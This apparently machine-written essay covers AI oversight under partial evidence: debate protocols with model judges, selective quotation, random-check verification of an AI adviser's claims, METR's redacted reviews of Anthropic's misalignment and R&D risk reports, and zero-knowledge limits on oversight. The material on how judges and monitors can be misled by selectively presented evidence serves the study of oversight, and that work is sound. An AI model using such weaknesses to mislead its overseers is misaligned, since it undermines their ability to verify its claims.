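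The two studies also gave the debaters different roles. In the October study, one debater always had to argue for something false, whereas the critic in the May study could agree with the proposer. The May study's baseline was a one-sided defence, and the October study's was the judge's own earlier answer. Kenton and colleagues had already shown that debate can beat the first baseline without beating the second.

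Finally, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were right about 85% of the time before they read anything, which left little room for improvement. Carro and colleagues chose their debater because it scored higher on general benchmarks, but it may not have been better than the judges at judging these 100 questions, so the first of Elasky and colleagues' conditions may not have held. Neither study used the other's tasks, so these explanations are plausible but untested.

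The older experiments are still more relevant to a judge who sees only quotations. The newer results also suggest that a model judge may treat an objection as one more opinion instead of checking it.

### What the opponent and the judge must do

Debate protects against selective quotation only if the opponent can read what the first debater left out. If the drug company gives both debaters only the same three reports, neither can read about the other seven trials, and the debate may never mention them.

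The shared source also has to be sound. If somebody has forged one of the ten reports, both debaters can quote it and the tool will verify their quotations. An opponent might notice that the report looks suspicious, but would need evidence from outside the collection to prove it was forged.

Even with a sound source and a well-informed opponent, the judge can draw the wrong conclusion from a fair-looking exchange, because equal limits on quotation can make a lopsided record look balanced. Suppose each debater may quote three reports, and the judge sees three positive trials and three negative ones, all verified. If the judge treats these six as the whole record, the same calculation as before gives a 69% probability that the drug works. With all ten reports, the probability is 4%.

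The opponent can say that four more trials failed, but that is an argument, not a verified quotation. A good judge would ask how many trials there were. If the debaters disagree, the judge can ask the one who claims more to quote a seventh report, which would prove that a further report exists. Quotations can't prove that there are no more, but it is reasonable evidence if an opponent who has read everything and wants to win can't produce one.

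Judges sometimes lack the patience to continue a debate. In a third of the wrong verdicts in Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning.

### Letting the judge choose what to check

A judge with only one adviser can reduce the adviser's influence by choosing which evidence to inspect. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, work out when this is enough to accept a claim. In their example, a language model says that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser picks one of J requirements at random and checks it against fixed records. If there is a conflict, the check exposes it with probability at least 1/J, whatever the model says.

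Repeated random checks build up evidence, but they are poor at finding rare flaws. If a tenth of the requirements in a large schedule were violated, 29 random checks would all pass less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). If only one requirement in 1,000 were violated, they would all pass about 97% of the time.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to be wrongly rejected. The researchers allow for reviewer mistakes, and they calculate the guaranteed minimum chance of accepting a true claim by multiplying together the reliability of each round. If the model always answers adequately and the reviewer carries out each check correctly 98% of the time, that minimum falls to 56% after 29 checks.

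A related procedure has been tested with models in both roles, but not with people. Answers accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some combinations of task and model pair, but not for others. The guarantee also holds only if the adviser can't edit or select the records, so it helps when the judge has access to the whole collection but not the time to read it.

### Evidence withheld from the public

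Outside reviews of AI companies have a similar structure. The company holds a record, an evaluator sees part of it, and the public sees the part that the evaluator may publish:

public evidence ⊆ evaluator's evidence ⊆ company's record

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, published three reviews of Anthropic in October and November 2026. The first, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), assesses Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning AI systems pursuing aims their developers didn't intend.

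The reviewers relied solely on the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, so the company had written all the evidence they used. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they thought the report was far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of only the public report would have had a more favourable view of that monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was accurate.

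METR had much broader access for the November work. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided its models for free. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

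METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.

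That leaves readers better informed than the drug company's checker, because they know that important evidence is missing and roughly what it concerns. But they still can't repeat the assessment, which matters more here than it would for a simple measurement. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

The importance of redaction varied across METR's work. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on an earlier Anthropic report, METR had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

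### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR's access also let it compare Anthropic's public and private wording. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in the public August report Anthropic described AI as speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

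The public sentence is consistent with a figure of 1.97, and a checker with the private report might well pass it. But most readers would probably take it to mean the factor was well below two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

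### A request from Parliament

On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) says that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions but can't give the committee the unredacted report. White repeats the concern about helping other developers and accepts that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work.

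Byrne (2026) replied that day in a letter with the same title. He argued that commercial sensitivity may justify not publishing material, but it doesn't prevent confidential disclosure to a parliamentary committee. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

Anthropic's reason is serious. Competitors would want details of how a company speeds up AI research, and releasing them could speed up the development that worries the committee. Because disclosure has real drawbacks, readers can't assume that the hidden evidence is unfavourable, as they could in the simplest disclosure games. But they can't assume that it is harmless either, since a company with something embarrassing to hide could give the same reason.

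Byrne's proposal answers much of the objection, provided the committee can keep the report secret. A second group of readers could then test METR's interpretation. But they would have only METR's report on the material Anthropic had shown METR, so they couldn't tell whether Anthropic had withheld something.

### Convincing an overseer without revealing the evidence

The zero-knowledge proofs used for bank balances and private searches might seem to solve this problem. In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) examine claims that depend on an outside source of answers, which they call an oracle. The oracle might be a doctor's judgement, a laboratory test or the web.

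In one of their examples, a company says that its secret molecule has certain properties. A partner wants proof, but testing the molecule requires a sample, which would reveal its structure. Let x be the published claim, w the secret structure, f the laboratory and D the procedure that checks the claim. The company has to prove that

there is a w for which D^f(x, w) = 1

without revealing w. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can do this for every such procedure, even if both parties may spend much longer than the original check takes.

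Their proof uses a simplified laboratory. Picture a table with one row for each possible molecule and one column for each test, where every entry is a random 0 or 1 and 0 means a pass. With 20 tests there are 2²⁰ rows, or about a million. The claim is that some row contains only zeros. Each row has a one-in-a-million chance of that, so about 37% of such tables have no all-zero row. Anyone can look up an entry, but only by naming the molecule. The argument then runs as follows:

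1. Take a table with no all-zero row. A cheat picks a molecule w at random, pretends that it passed every test, and follows the honest method for proving it.
2. In a second table, which differs only in that w really did pass every test, an honest company would send exactly the same messages. There the partner should accept.
3. In the first table the partner should reject. Since the messages are identical, the partner can tell the tables apart only by looking up an entry in row w.
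4. To look up that entry, the partner has to know w, which is the secret.

Any method that reliably catches cheats will therefore sometimes reveal the molecule, and the probability doesn't shrink towards zero as the table grows.

Adding an opponent doesn't help keep the secret. If both debaters know it, a dishonest one can tell the judge. If only the honest debater knows it, Chiesa and colleagues prove that no debate can keep it from both the judge and the opponent for every such procedure.

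Private proofs about fixed data and ordinary calculations, such as V3DB's search proofs, still work despite this result. The difficulty arises when the overseer would have to consult an outside source about the secret itself.

The remedy is for the source to sign its answers. When someone asks q, the laboratory returns the answer a with a signature σ on the pair (q, a). The company can then prove in zero knowledge that it holds validly signed results that satisfy D, and the partner doesn't have to consult the laboratory. Chiesa and colleagues prove that this works for every procedure of this kind, assuming only that suitable hash functions exist. Checking the proof can also take far less time than running the procedure. But the partner has to trust the laboratory to sign only genuine results and protect its key, and the laboratory still sees the molecule.

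A person can sign a judgement in the same way. The procedure would need somebody to interpret evidence as ambiguous as Anthropic's, and METR could sign its interpretation. The public would then have a proof that a published conclusion followed from METR's signed judgements, but would still be trusting METR much as it does now.

Signed evidence can also be selective. The company's proof shows only that some w passes the check. If the check requires three signed reports of successful drug trials, a company that also has seven unfavourable reports can pass it honestly, and the overseer won't see any of them, including the three. The overseer, not the company, therefore has to decide what D requires, as with queries to a trial registry.
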